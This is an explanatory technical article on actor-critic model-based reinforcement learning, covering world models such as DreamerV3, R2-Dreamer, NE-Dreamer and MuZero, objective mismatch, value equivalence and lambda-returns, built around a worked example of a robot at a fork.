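# Actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning: how the actor, the critic and the world model share the choice of actions

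## Reinforcement learning and the three learned parts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, the program learns three things: a rule for acting (the actor), an estimate of how much reward lies ahead (the critic), and a predictor of what each action leads to (the world model). Well-known agents with these parts include the Dreamer series, MuZero and TD-MPC2. The main reason for learning a world model is to reduce the number of real interactions the program needs. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that methods without a world model may need a great many interactions with the environment before they find a good way to act, which is a problem wherever real interactions are hard to collect.

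The drawback of this arrangement is that several parts affect every choice. A bad choice can start in any of them, and an observer often cannot tell which from the behaviour alone.

### Agent, environment and return

The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step t, the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ and a new state sₜ₊₁. The reward function, which the designers or the environment fix in advance, maps states and actions to rewards. Often the agent cannot observe the whole state (a robot in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it), so it bases its actions on an internal summary of what it has observed so far. In many modern agents, this summary is a compact learned representation called the latent state.

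Since an action can pay off much later, the agent aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of future rewards with a discount for delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues at each step, in which case γ = 0.9 gives the agent a horizon of roughly ten steps.

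For example, a robot stands at a fork, with γ = 0.9. Turning left takes it to L and turning right takes it to R, and neither turn earns a reward. On the next step, the robot earns 5 if it is at L, while at R it earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The episode then ends. So L is worth 5, and R is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. Because those rewards are one step further away at the fork, turning left is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot should turn left.

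### Actor, critic and world model

The actor, or policy π, is a learned function that maps the current state to a probability for each action. At the fork it might give left 0.9 and right 0.1. In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) treats the actor and the critic as two of several subsystems inside the animal, and warns against equating the actor with the whole agent.

The critic, or value function V, is a learned estimate of the return that will follow from a state if the agent goes on acting as it does now. A variant, Q(s, a), estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the value of the next one, s′:

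V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here E is the average over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. For a given policy, only one function satisfies this equation in every state, so a learner that makes it hold everywhere has found the right values. If the robot always turns left, V(fork) = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Changing only the actor, so that the robot tosses a coin instead, lowers V(fork) to 4.05.

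While the critic is still learning, the two sides of the equation disagree. The gap after a single real step is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learning rule moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards r + γV(s′). Correcting one guess with a later one in this way is called bootstrapping. Barto acknowledged that this seems odd, but argued that the later guess is slightly better informed because it includes one real reward.

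Suppose the robot's critic starts with every value at zero and corrects half of each error. On its first trip to the left, the robot learns nothing at the fork, because V(L) is still 0. At L it earns 5, so the error is 5 and V(L) rises to 2.5. On the second trip, the error at the fork is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, and the error at L is down to 2.5. The reward thus affects predictions one step further back with each visit, until the predictions match what happens. Even then, individual errors may remain. With V(R) correctly at 4, each visit to R produces an error of +6 or −4, and only their average, weighted by 0.4 and 0.6, is zero.

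The actor needs to know whether an action was better or worse than the usual run of things in that state. The advantage measures this:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For a robot that normally turns left, a right turn has an advantage of 3.6 − 4.5 = −0.9. The TD error after a right turn is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 4.5, which is also −0.9. The two match because, when the critic is accurate, the average TD error after an action equals that action's advantage. The TD error can therefore train both the actor and the critic. In the scheme that Barto describes, a positive error strengthens the tendency to repeat the action, a negative error weakens it, and the weights for the actions not taken don't change.

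The world model learns to predict the next state, and usually the reward, from a state and an action. A correct model of the fork predicts that a right turn leads to R and that R then gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.4. The model does not rank the two turns. Ranking them requires adding up the predicted rewards and comparing the totals, either during training or by planning just before the robot moves.

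### Where the parts came from

The critic learns by a temporal-difference method. Sutton, who analysed these methods as a class in 1988, traced them to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to modify the earlier one. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, paired such a critic with a separate actor. The task was to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. The only training signal was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, which could be long after the push that caused the failure. The actor and the critic were each a single neuron-like element. The actor held the policy, and the critic learned to turn the rare failure signal into a moment-to-moment evaluation of the pushes.

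This system had no world model. Six years later, Barto, Sutton and Watkins explained in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that the real cart filled that role. They added in a footnote that learners of this kind could benefit greatly from a model, and pointed to Sutton's forthcoming Dyna architecture. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis later analysed mathematically a class of algorithms in which the critic learns from TD errors and the actor follows an approximate gradient, each at its own speed.

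Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) described two recurrent networks (networks with internal memory), a controller and a model. The model learned to predict the controller's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that reported the reward. The controller learned by using the model to calculate how a small change in the controller's output would change the predicted pain. In an extension, Schmidhuber retrained the pain-predicting units to forecast the discounted sum of all future pain, which made them a critic, so the design now combined an actor, a critic and a world model. Thrun's *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990) used a learned model for planning. One network proposed a plan, and gradient descent through a chain of world models improved it before the robot carried it out.

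In Schmidhuber's early pole-balancing experiments with a critic that predicted four kinds of pain, all five test runs kept the pole balanced for more than 30,000 steps in a single trial within 750 failures. The longest trial in an earlier study had lasted about 29,000 steps, after more than 7,000 failures. In a harder version, the system was not given the speeds of the cart and pole. The best results there came from using exact equations in place of the learned model, and even then the pole did not stay up indefinitely.

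Schmidhuber also listed ways a learned model could mislead the controller. One of them, which he called deadlock, can happen at the fork. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 3 from L instead of the correct 5. The left turn then appears to be worth 2.7 and the right turn 3.6, so the robot always goes right and never gets the experience at L that would correct the model.

### Reward, predicted reward, value and preference

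Four quantities in these agents are easy to mix up, partly because three of them have the same units. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls. Older terminology adds to the confusion, because Barto called the source of reward a "fixed critic" and the learned value function an "adaptive critic", whereas later writers usually use "critic" only for the learned part. The table gives all four quantities for a well-trained robot at the fork.

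| Quantity | Origin | Turning left at the fork | Moving on from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Designers or environment | 0 | 10 or 0 |
| Reward predictor (part of the world model) | Learning from past rewards | 0 | 4 on average |
| Critic's value | Learning from rewards and later values | 4.5 | 4 |
| Actor's preference | Learning from advantages | Probability 0.9, say | No choice to make |

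The reward predictor and the critic give the same number at R only because the episode ends there. At the fork, the left turn itself earns no reward, so the reward predictor should output 0 for it. The critic's 4.5 is correct because it includes the reward that comes later. The actor's 0.9 is the probability of turning left, not an amount of reward, so it doesn't mean that left is nine times as good as right.

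The reward function is the only part that is not learned, and it can also be at fault. If the designers wrote a rule that fails to express what they wanted, the agent can behave badly even when all the learned parts are accurate. Murphy discusses this as reward hacking.

### Three faults that all send the robot right

Suppose the reward function is correct but the robot still keeps turning right. The turns have equal expected value when R is worth 5, or equivalently when R gives its reward half the time. An error must therefore either push the robot's estimates past that point or affect its choice without going through them.

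Perhaps R used to give a reward more often, and the actor learned to turn right with probability 0.9. The critic and the model have since adjusted to the change, but the actor has not. The robot now averages 0.9 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 3.69, but would average 4.5 if it always turned left. The advantage of a left turn is +0.81 and that of a right turn is only −0.09. Training will correct the actor slowly, because the robot turns left, and so gets the stronger learning signal, on only one visit in ten.

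A run of lucky payouts could lead the critic to put V(R) at 8. The right turn would then look worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 against 4.5, and an actor that learns from this critic would come to prefer it, however good the model is. Payouts on real visits to R average 4, so the TD errors would average −4 at first and pull the estimate back down toward 4.

**A model that puts the probability at 0.8** does not always change the robot's choice. If the agent looks one step ahead, the model correctly predicts that a right turn leads to R, a sound critic gives R a value of 4, and the robot goes left. If the agent looks two steps ahead, the calculation uses the faulty prediction and gives 0.9 × (0.8 × 10) = 7.2, so the robot goes right. The fault can also affect the choice through training. Many agents train the critic on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards that the actor and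 the world model generate without acting in the real environment. In these rollouts R gives a reward of 10 four times in five, so the critic learns V(R) = 8 and the actor learns to turn right.

At that point the critic would contain the same wrong value as before, but retraining the critic on more imagined rollouts would not fix the error. In those rollouts the payouts from R average 8, so the TD errors average zero and the critic is correct about the world that the model describes. The correction has to come from real visits to R, and if the critic trains only on imagined rollouts, those visits have to correct the model first.

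### One cycle of acting and learning

In a typical agent of this kind, a cycle begins with the robot at the fork. The actor assigns probabilities to the two turns, and the agent samples one, though some agents first use the model and the critic to check or revise the actor's proposal. The environment then moves the robot, and the reward function computes the reward. The agent stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in memory.

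The three parts learn using that memory. The world model adjusts its predictions towards the recorded next states and rewards. The actor and the model then generate imagined rollouts from some of the recorded states, using the reward predictor in place of the reward function. The critic adjusts its values to reduce its errors along these rollouts, or along the recorded steps in agents that train it on real experience. The actor makes actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate more likely, and those that turned out worse less likely. When the robot next reaches the fork, the changed actor proposes the turn, which also affects the experience the model will learn from next.

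## What the world model learns to predict

So far, the states in the fork example have had names (the fork itself, L and R), but a real robot gets a camera image at each step instead of a named state. The world model has to turn these images into a latent state from which it can predict what each turn leads to. What the designers train the model to predict affects what information the latent state keeps. Some agents predict the images, some predict a compressed code of the images, and MuZero predicts only the quantities it uses to choose actions.

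### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe DreamerV3, which they ran on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), whose latent state has two parts. The deterministic memory hₜ is a fixed function of what came before, and the stochastic state zₜ is a random sample that carries whatever could not be predicted from the memory.

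| Part | Computation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) | Carries the past forward |
| Encoder | zₜ ~ q(zₜ \| hₜ, xₜ) | Codes the new image xₜ, given the memory |
| Dynamics predictor | ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ \| hₜ) | Guesses that code without the image |
| Decoder | x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ \| hₜ, zₜ) | Reconstructs the image |
| Reward predictor | r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ \| hₜ, zₜ) | Guesses the reward |
| Continuation predictor | ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ \| hₜ, zₜ) | Guesses whether the episode goes on |

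When the robot reaches the fork, the encoder combines the image with the memory of the corridor and samples a code. The actor takes the memory and the code as input and chooses an action, such as turning right. The model then updates the memory using the old latent state and the action. The dynamics predictor can then predict the next code before the new image arrives. When it arrives, the encoder produces the actual code, and the difference between the predicted and actual codes is a training signal.

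An imagined rollout uses the same loop without the images. The guessed code replaces the encoder's code, the actor picks another action, and the memory updates. The rollout doesn't use the decoder, because the actor and the critic work directly on latent states, but the decoder is still useful for inspecting the model's predictions. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images of a maze and a list of actions, and decoded its predictions into 45 further frames.

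The stochastic state is a set of variables that each take one of several categories. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, explains that using a single bell curve instead of categories can misrepresent the future. If the future holds either a left path or a right path, the curve centres on a middle path that does not exist. Wong built a Dreamer with bell-curve states for a chase game in which the predators switch at random between two strategies. Tracking two samples in parallel instead of one improved the average score from −9.21 to −8.79, where 0 is perfect. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the gain is smaller than the variation between random seeds and Wong did not compare either agent with the categorical version.

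### What each term of Dreamer's loss does

Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, added up over the steps of a recorded sequence:

L = 1 × L_pred + 1 × L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction loss covers the decoder and the two other predictors:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The world model's prediction loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the image and reward that actually occurred, and to the episode's actual continuation or end. Rewards and sensor readings can differ greatly in size, so Dreamer first compresses large numbers with a logarithm-like function, which turns 10 into about 2.4 and 1,000 into about 6.9.

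The other two losses both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the encoder's probability distribution over codes is from the dynamics predictor's. Suppose a lamp at R lights up whenever R pays, and the encoder records whether it is lit with near certainty. A predictor that gives the lamp a 0.4 probability of lighting has a divergence of ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 when it lights and ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 when it stays dark, which averages 0.67. The faulty predictor from the previous section, which gives a probability of 0.8, averages 1.05. No predictor can bring the average to zero while the code records the lamp, because the payouts are random.

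There are two ways to shrink this divergence. One is to improve the guess, and the other is to make the code easier to guess. Dreamer separates them by holding one side fixed each time:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[fixed q ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ fixed p])

The dynamics loss moves the predictor's output towards the encoder's codes. The representation loss moves the codes towards the predictor's output, at a tenth of the weight. If the representation loss were too strong, the encoder could leave the lamp out of its codes, which would remove the divergence but also the information about payouts. The max(1, …) guards against this. Once the divergence over the whole stochastic state is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both losses have zero gradient and only the prediction loss continues to train the model.

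Earlier versions of Dreamer needed different weights on the representation loss for different kinds of images. Detailed 3D scenes needed more simplification, while in some games a single pixel could matter. According to Hafner and colleagues, the threshold and the small weight together made one setting work for both kinds of images.

They also tested which training signals the latent state depends on. On 14 tasks, they blocked the learning signal from either image reconstruction or reward and value prediction from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. A possible reason is that images contain information that rewards lack. At the fork, for example, both turns earn a reward of 0, so the reward on that step contains no information about where the robot went, while the next image contains a great deal.

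### Dreamer without a decoder

A drawback of reconstruction, however, is that a pixel-by-pixel loss gives most weight to whatever fills most of the image. If the robot's camera shows a large brick wall and a tiny lamp, the model can lower its loss more by getting the bricks right than by getting the lamp right.

Designers can remove the decoder and instead compare latent states with embeddings, the vectors that the encoder computes from the images. The encoder can then collapse, giving every image nearly the same embedding, which is easy to match but useless. Many decoder-free agents, including TD-MPC2, prevent this with data augmentation. They randomly shift the training images and train the encoder to treat the shifted copies alike. However, a shift of a few pixels can hide or cut off a very small object.

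Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, removed both the decoder and the augmentation and kept the rest of DreamerV3. In place of the reconstruction loss, they used one called Barlow Twins. A linear layer projects the latent state into the same space as the embedding of the current image. The loss then depends on a table C, where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch of training steps, between feature i of the projected state and feature j of the embedding:

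L_BT = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is zero when each feature of the projected state matches its counterpart in the embedding. A constant output correlates with nothing, so the first sum penalizes collapse. The second sum, weighted by α = 0.0005, penalizes features that duplicate one another. Without it, every feature could track the scene's brightness and still match its counterpart perfectly.

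R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on 20 simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and on average across 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. It did substantially better on five tasks that Morihira and colleagues had made harder by shrinking the important objects, with a ball reduced to a twelfth of its size and a pole to a twentieth of its width. They report these scores as learning curves rather than numbers. R2-Dreamer took 4.4 hours to train for a million steps, compared with 7.0 for their own DreamerV3 code and 6.6 for the original authors' faster version.

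Adding random image shifts to R2-Dreamer barely helped on the standard tasks and clearly hurt on tasks with tiny objects, which supports the argument against augmentation. The case against reconstruction is narrower, because R2-Dreamer's largest gains came on a benchmark designed to expose the weakness of reconstruction, and Morihira and colleagues left tests with moving, irrelevant backgrounds for future work.

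R2-Dreamer removes the decoder, but its loss still targets the current image. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) moves the target one step into the future. In its agent, NE-Dreamer, a small transformer (a network that can draw on every earlier step in the sequence) takes the latent states and actions so far and predicts the embedding of the next image. A Barlow Twins loss compares this prediction with the actual embedding. Dreamer's dynamics loss already trains a one-step prediction, but only of what the code contains. NE-Dreamer's loss encourages the model to keep details that help predict the next image, even when those details are out of sight.

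Bredis and colleagues tested this on four "Rooms" tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment where an agent must remember what it saw and find its way around. After 50 million steps, NE-Dreamer scored well above DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro (a decoder-free agent that uses augmentation) on all four. These results, too, appear as curves, averaged over five seeds. When they kept the transformer but used the current embedding as the target, nearly all the gain disappeared. Performance also collapsed when they removed the transformer. On the Control Suite, where many agents already score close to the maximum, NE-Dreamer only matched the others.

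All the world-model agents in that comparison had 12 million parameters, the smallest of the six sizes that Hafner and colleagues trained. They found that DreamerV3 improves steadily up to 400 million parameters, so the lead might shrink with larger models. Bredis and colleagues also leave open whether their method can match reconstruction where fine visual detail matters.

Morihira and colleagues also ran a Dreamer with no decoder and nothing in its place, and it did markedly worse than R2-Dreamer. Taken with the DreamerV3 experiment, these results suggest that Dreamer needs some rich training signal from the images, but that the signal doesn't necessarily have to come from reconstructing pixels.

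### When better predictions lead to worse decisions

All of these losses train the model to be accurate, but the agent's objective is a high return. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this difference objective mismatch. The model maximizes the likelihood of recorded transitions, and the controller then uses the model to maximize reward, but the model's training does not depend on how good the resulting decisions are.

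At the fork, a model that predicts better overall can still lead the robot to make the wrong turn. Of 100 recorded steps, 90 are in corridors and 10 are at R, where four of the visits gave a reward. Model X assigns the correct next view a probability of 0.9 in the corridors, but puts the chance of a reward at R at 0.8. Model Y assigns the correct next view only 0.8 in the corridors, but has the correct chance of a reward at R, 0.4. The total log-likelihood is about −20.0 for X and −26.8 for Y, so X is the better predictor overall. But a robot that plans two steps ahead turns right when it uses X and correctly turns left when it uses Y.

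Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of a cart with a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, the "half cheetah". They used PETS, an agent that plans with its model and has no actor or critic. PETS tended to earn more reward with models that had a higher likelihood on data from expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend on data spread across the whole range of states.

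The researchers then searched for a bad model. They started from a cart-pole model that gave a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that accurate but harmful models exist close to good ones. It doesn't show that ordinary training often finds them, because the search was designed to find one. The comparison across thousands of models is better evidence of how often accuracy fails to predict reward.

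As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trained the model and the policy on one objective, a lower bound on the expected return. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from the model's, the model learns to produce realistic ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model is unrealistic. An algorithm loosely based on this bound was competitive with earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the remedies and concluded that the best way to train the model was still unresolved.

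### MuZero's training loss

MuZero does not predict observations at all. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes its three networks. The first encodes the real state sₜ into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action, and outputs the next latent state and a reward. The third outputs a policy and a value for any latent state. MuZero has no decoder, and its loss does not compare the predicted latent state with an encoding of the next observation.

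For training, MuZero takes a piece of a real episode, encodes its first state, and runs the model forward K steps using the actions that the agent really took. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) writes the loss as

lₜ = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [CE(π̂ᵏ, πᵏ) + CE(v̂ᵏ, vᵏ) + CE(r̂ᵏ, rᵏ)]

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the prediction matches its target. The hats mark the model's predictions k steps ahead, and each has its own target:

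- The reward target rᵏ is the real reward.
- The policy target πᵏ is the share of attention that each action received in the tree search MuZero runs before it moves.
- The value target vᵏ is the sum of the next n real rewards, discounted, plus a discounted value estimate from the search n steps later.

For a recorded left turn, the reward targets would be 0 at the fork and 5 at L, and the value targets would be 4.5 and 5. The model could match these targets without storing anything about what L looks like. All the networks learn together, so the latent state comes to encode whatever helps predict these three quantities.

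### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of why such a model can be enough. It starts from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, a model produces an updated value for every state:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

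Here r and s′ are the model's predictions. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same update in every state for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱, even if they differ in other ways.

Suppose the right turn leads to a blue room or a green room with equal probability, and each room gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.4. Model A predicts this correctly, while model B always predicts the blue room. As long as the value function assigns both rooms a value of 4, both models value the right turn at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so a robot using either would turn left. But B is wrong about the colour half the time. Training with a likelihood loss would rule out B, because B gives zero probability to a room that the robot regularly sees.

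The equivalence depends on the policies and functions included. With a function that gives the rooms different values, A and B are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models can only shrink as Π and 𝒱 grow. They also prove that with all policies and all functions included, only a perfect model is left, if the agent can represent one.

Training for value equivalence helps when the model is too small to represent everything. Even if a small model exists that produces exactly the right updates, maximum-likelihood training may find a different one, because it reduces prediction errors without regard to their effect on values. Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using models with limited capacity on a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and cart-pole. Training for value equivalence led to better policies, most clearly when capacity was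 most limited.

They suggested that the same principle explains MuZero's success. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), made the link more exact by showing, as He and colleagues summarize it, that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a value-equivalence loss. Driving this simplified loss to zero would also drive the value-equivalence loss to zero, though real training does not get that far.

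### How well MuZero's model judges other policies

Jinke He and colleagues measured the error in the rewards that MuZero's learned model predicts. They trained agents with 30 random seeds on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all in versions without randomness. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted with the total from the real environment.

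The model was very accurate over short horizons when evaluating MuZero's own behaviour, but its errors grew towards the longest horizon it had trained on (ten steps, or five in Breakout). The researchers also evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Breakout and Lunar Lander. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error in its predicted value. Models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model's estimate of its value is too low.

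A direct test of planning removed the actor's usual guidance from the search, so that the search started with no preference between actions. The test also replaced the critic's estimates with rollouts in the model, to isolate the model's contribution. Unguided search worked with a perfect model, but with MuZero's own model it worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the actor's guidance helped, partly because it kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. Even then, planning did only modestly better than the actor alone in two of the games and no better in Breakout.

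MuZero's model is approximately value equivalent only for policies close to those that collected its data. He et al. speculate that the model's main benefit may be to help the networks represent values and policies, rather than to let the search discover new behaviour. They did not run the same tests on models that learn from images, but they suggest that such models might generalize better when data are scarce.

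### Using the model again with a new reward function

Suppose the designers change the reward function so that the blue room always gives a reward of 6, the green room gives nothing, and L still gives 5. The right turn is now worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 6) = 2.7, so the robot should still go left. Model A gives this answer. Model B still predicts the blue room every time, which gives the right turn a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and sends the robot right. Collecting new experience would correct model B, but the main reason for having a model was to need less experience.

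An agent learns something like A or something like B depending on what its training required it to tell apart. Besides predicting rewards, the four agents are trained on the following targets.

| Agent | Additional training target | Reason to separate the two rooms while both are worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Current image | The images differ |
| R2-Dreamer | Embedding of the current image | The embeddings differ, if the encoder registers colour |
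| NE-Dreamer | Embedding of the next image | The same |
| MuZero | Values and search results | None |

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) makes the general case for the upper rows, arguing that a model that learns how the environment works, separately from any task, can serve a new task once the designers redefine the reward function. The agent would still need a new reward predictor, critic and actor, but could keep its model of how the environment works. Hafner and colleagues similarly suggest that their finding about reconstruction might let later agents learn a model from data without rewards. Both are arguments rather than tests. Morihira and colleagues trained a separate agent for each Meta-World task, so their results do not show whether one model could serve two tasks.

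Learning from images doesn't guarantee a reusable model either. When Lambert and colleagues trained cart-pole models only on data from an agent pursuing its task, the models predicted poorly in the rest of the state space. Similarly, a robot that has spent months turning left has few images of either room on the right, so its model may predict those rooms poorly even if its loss is low. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a similar distinction, in which a model that fits only the agent's usual experience is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

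The argument from wasted capacity has its best support in Grimm and colleagues' small experiments and in R2-Dreamer's results with tiny objects. But R2-Dreamer saved capacity by no longer predicting pixels, and it still learned from more than rewards and values. When researchers left Dreamer with little more than those task signals, it did worse even on the task it was training for. For agents of this type, the recent evidence therefore favours predicting the images in a compact form over training the model only for the critic, even when the reward function stays the same.

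## How the critic scores imagined futures

An agent can run any world model forward only a short way before errors build up, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps at a time. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. There, 15 steps last three quarters of a second, while experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Most imagined rollouts therefore end long before the rewards that their actions lead to, and the critic has to estimate the rewards that come after the last imagined step.

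DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so an agent that earns a reward of 1 on every step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333. The first 15 rewards contribute 14.7 of that, and the remaining 96% comes after the rollout ends.

### The λ-return

Suppose an imagined rollout passes through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, and the model predicts the rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ along the way. The agent can then build three different training targets for V(s₁):

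G⁽¹⁾ = r₁ + γV(s₂)

G⁽²⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₃)

G⁽³⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₄)

The first target uses one predicted reward and leaves the rest to the critic. The third uses all three predicted rewards and consults the critic only at the end. The λ-return is a weighted average of all three, with weights 1 − λ, λ(1 − λ) and λ². Every target starts with r₁ and multiplies what follows by γ, so the agent can compute the same average by working backwards through the rollout. Writing Yₜ for the λ-return at step t:

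Yₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λYₜ₊₁]

At the last step there is no later λ-return, so the target is the reward plus γ times the critic's estimate. Dreamer also multiplies the part after rₜ by the predicted continuation flag, which removes all later value when the model predicts the end of the episode.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the critic's estimates for the three following states are 0.5, 0.8 and 2. From last to first, the targets are:

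Y₃ = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

Y₂ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2.8) = 1.62

Y₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.62) = 0.954

The weighted average gives the same value for s₁. The three targets are 0.45, 0.648 and 2.268, and with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 they average 0.954.

Changing λ changes how far the reward of 1 and the high final estimate reach back:

| λ | Target for s₁ | Target for s₂ | Target for s₃ |
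|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 1.62 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.10 | 2.43 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.52 | 2.8 |

With λ = 0, each target covers only one step, so a high reward or value at the end of the rollout takes several rounds of training to affect the target for s₁. With λ = 1, it affects that target immediately, but the critic still matters because its final estimate supplies 0.729 × 2 = 1.458 of the 2.268. A longer rollout would shrink that share, since each extra step multiplies the final estimate by another γ. λ makes no difference in a one-step rollout.

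Hafner and colleagues set λ to 0.95. Over 15 steps, this puts about half the weight (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49) on the target that uses every predicted reward.

Whether a fault turns the robot the wrong way at the fork depends on λ. In a rollout that goes right and then collects the reward at R, the model might overstate the average payout as 8 while the critic correctly has V(R) = 4. The average target for the right turn is then 0.9 × [(1 − λ) × 4 + λ × 8] = 3.6 + 3.6λ, which exceeds the left turn's 4.5 once λ is above 0.25. If instead the critic wrongly has V(R) = 8 and the model is correct, the target is 7.2 − 3.6λ, which stays above 4.5 until λ reaches 0.75, so no single λ protects the robot against both faults.

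### Using the model only to improve the critic's targets

An agent can also keep training on recorded states and use the model only to compute better targets. *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Feinberg, Wan and colleagues, 2018) added this to DDPG, an actor-critic agent without a world model. Starting from a recorded state, the model and the current actor generate H steps. The target is the sum of the H discounted rewards plus γᴴ times the critic's estimate of the last state's value. The λ-return averages targets of different lengths, while this method uses only the longest.

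If the model is accurate for H steps, the only error in the target is the critic's error at the last state, multiplied by γᴴ. The target's mean squared error is therefore γ²ᴴ times the critic's at that state. With γ = 0.9, that is 53% for three steps and 12% for ten.

The critic is often less accurate on imagined states than on recorded ones, because the recorded states come from older or more exploratory behaviour, while the rollout follows the current actor. The argument depends on the critic being equally accurate on both, so Feinberg and colleagues trained the critic on every state along the rollout as well as on the recorded state at its start.

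The experiments with value expansion used three simulated robots. Imagined rollouts lasted H = 10 steps for a running "cheetah" and a swimmer, but only 3 for a two-legged walker, because the model predicted its movements poorly. Value expansion learned faster than plain DDPG and than a method that stores imagined steps in a buffer for later reuse, although the gain was smaller on the walker. Another experiment on the cheetah replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. Longer rollouts then kept helping, by less each time, but only if the critic also trained on the imagined states. Without that training, lengthening the rollout beyond a certain point made performance worse, even though the model was perfect.

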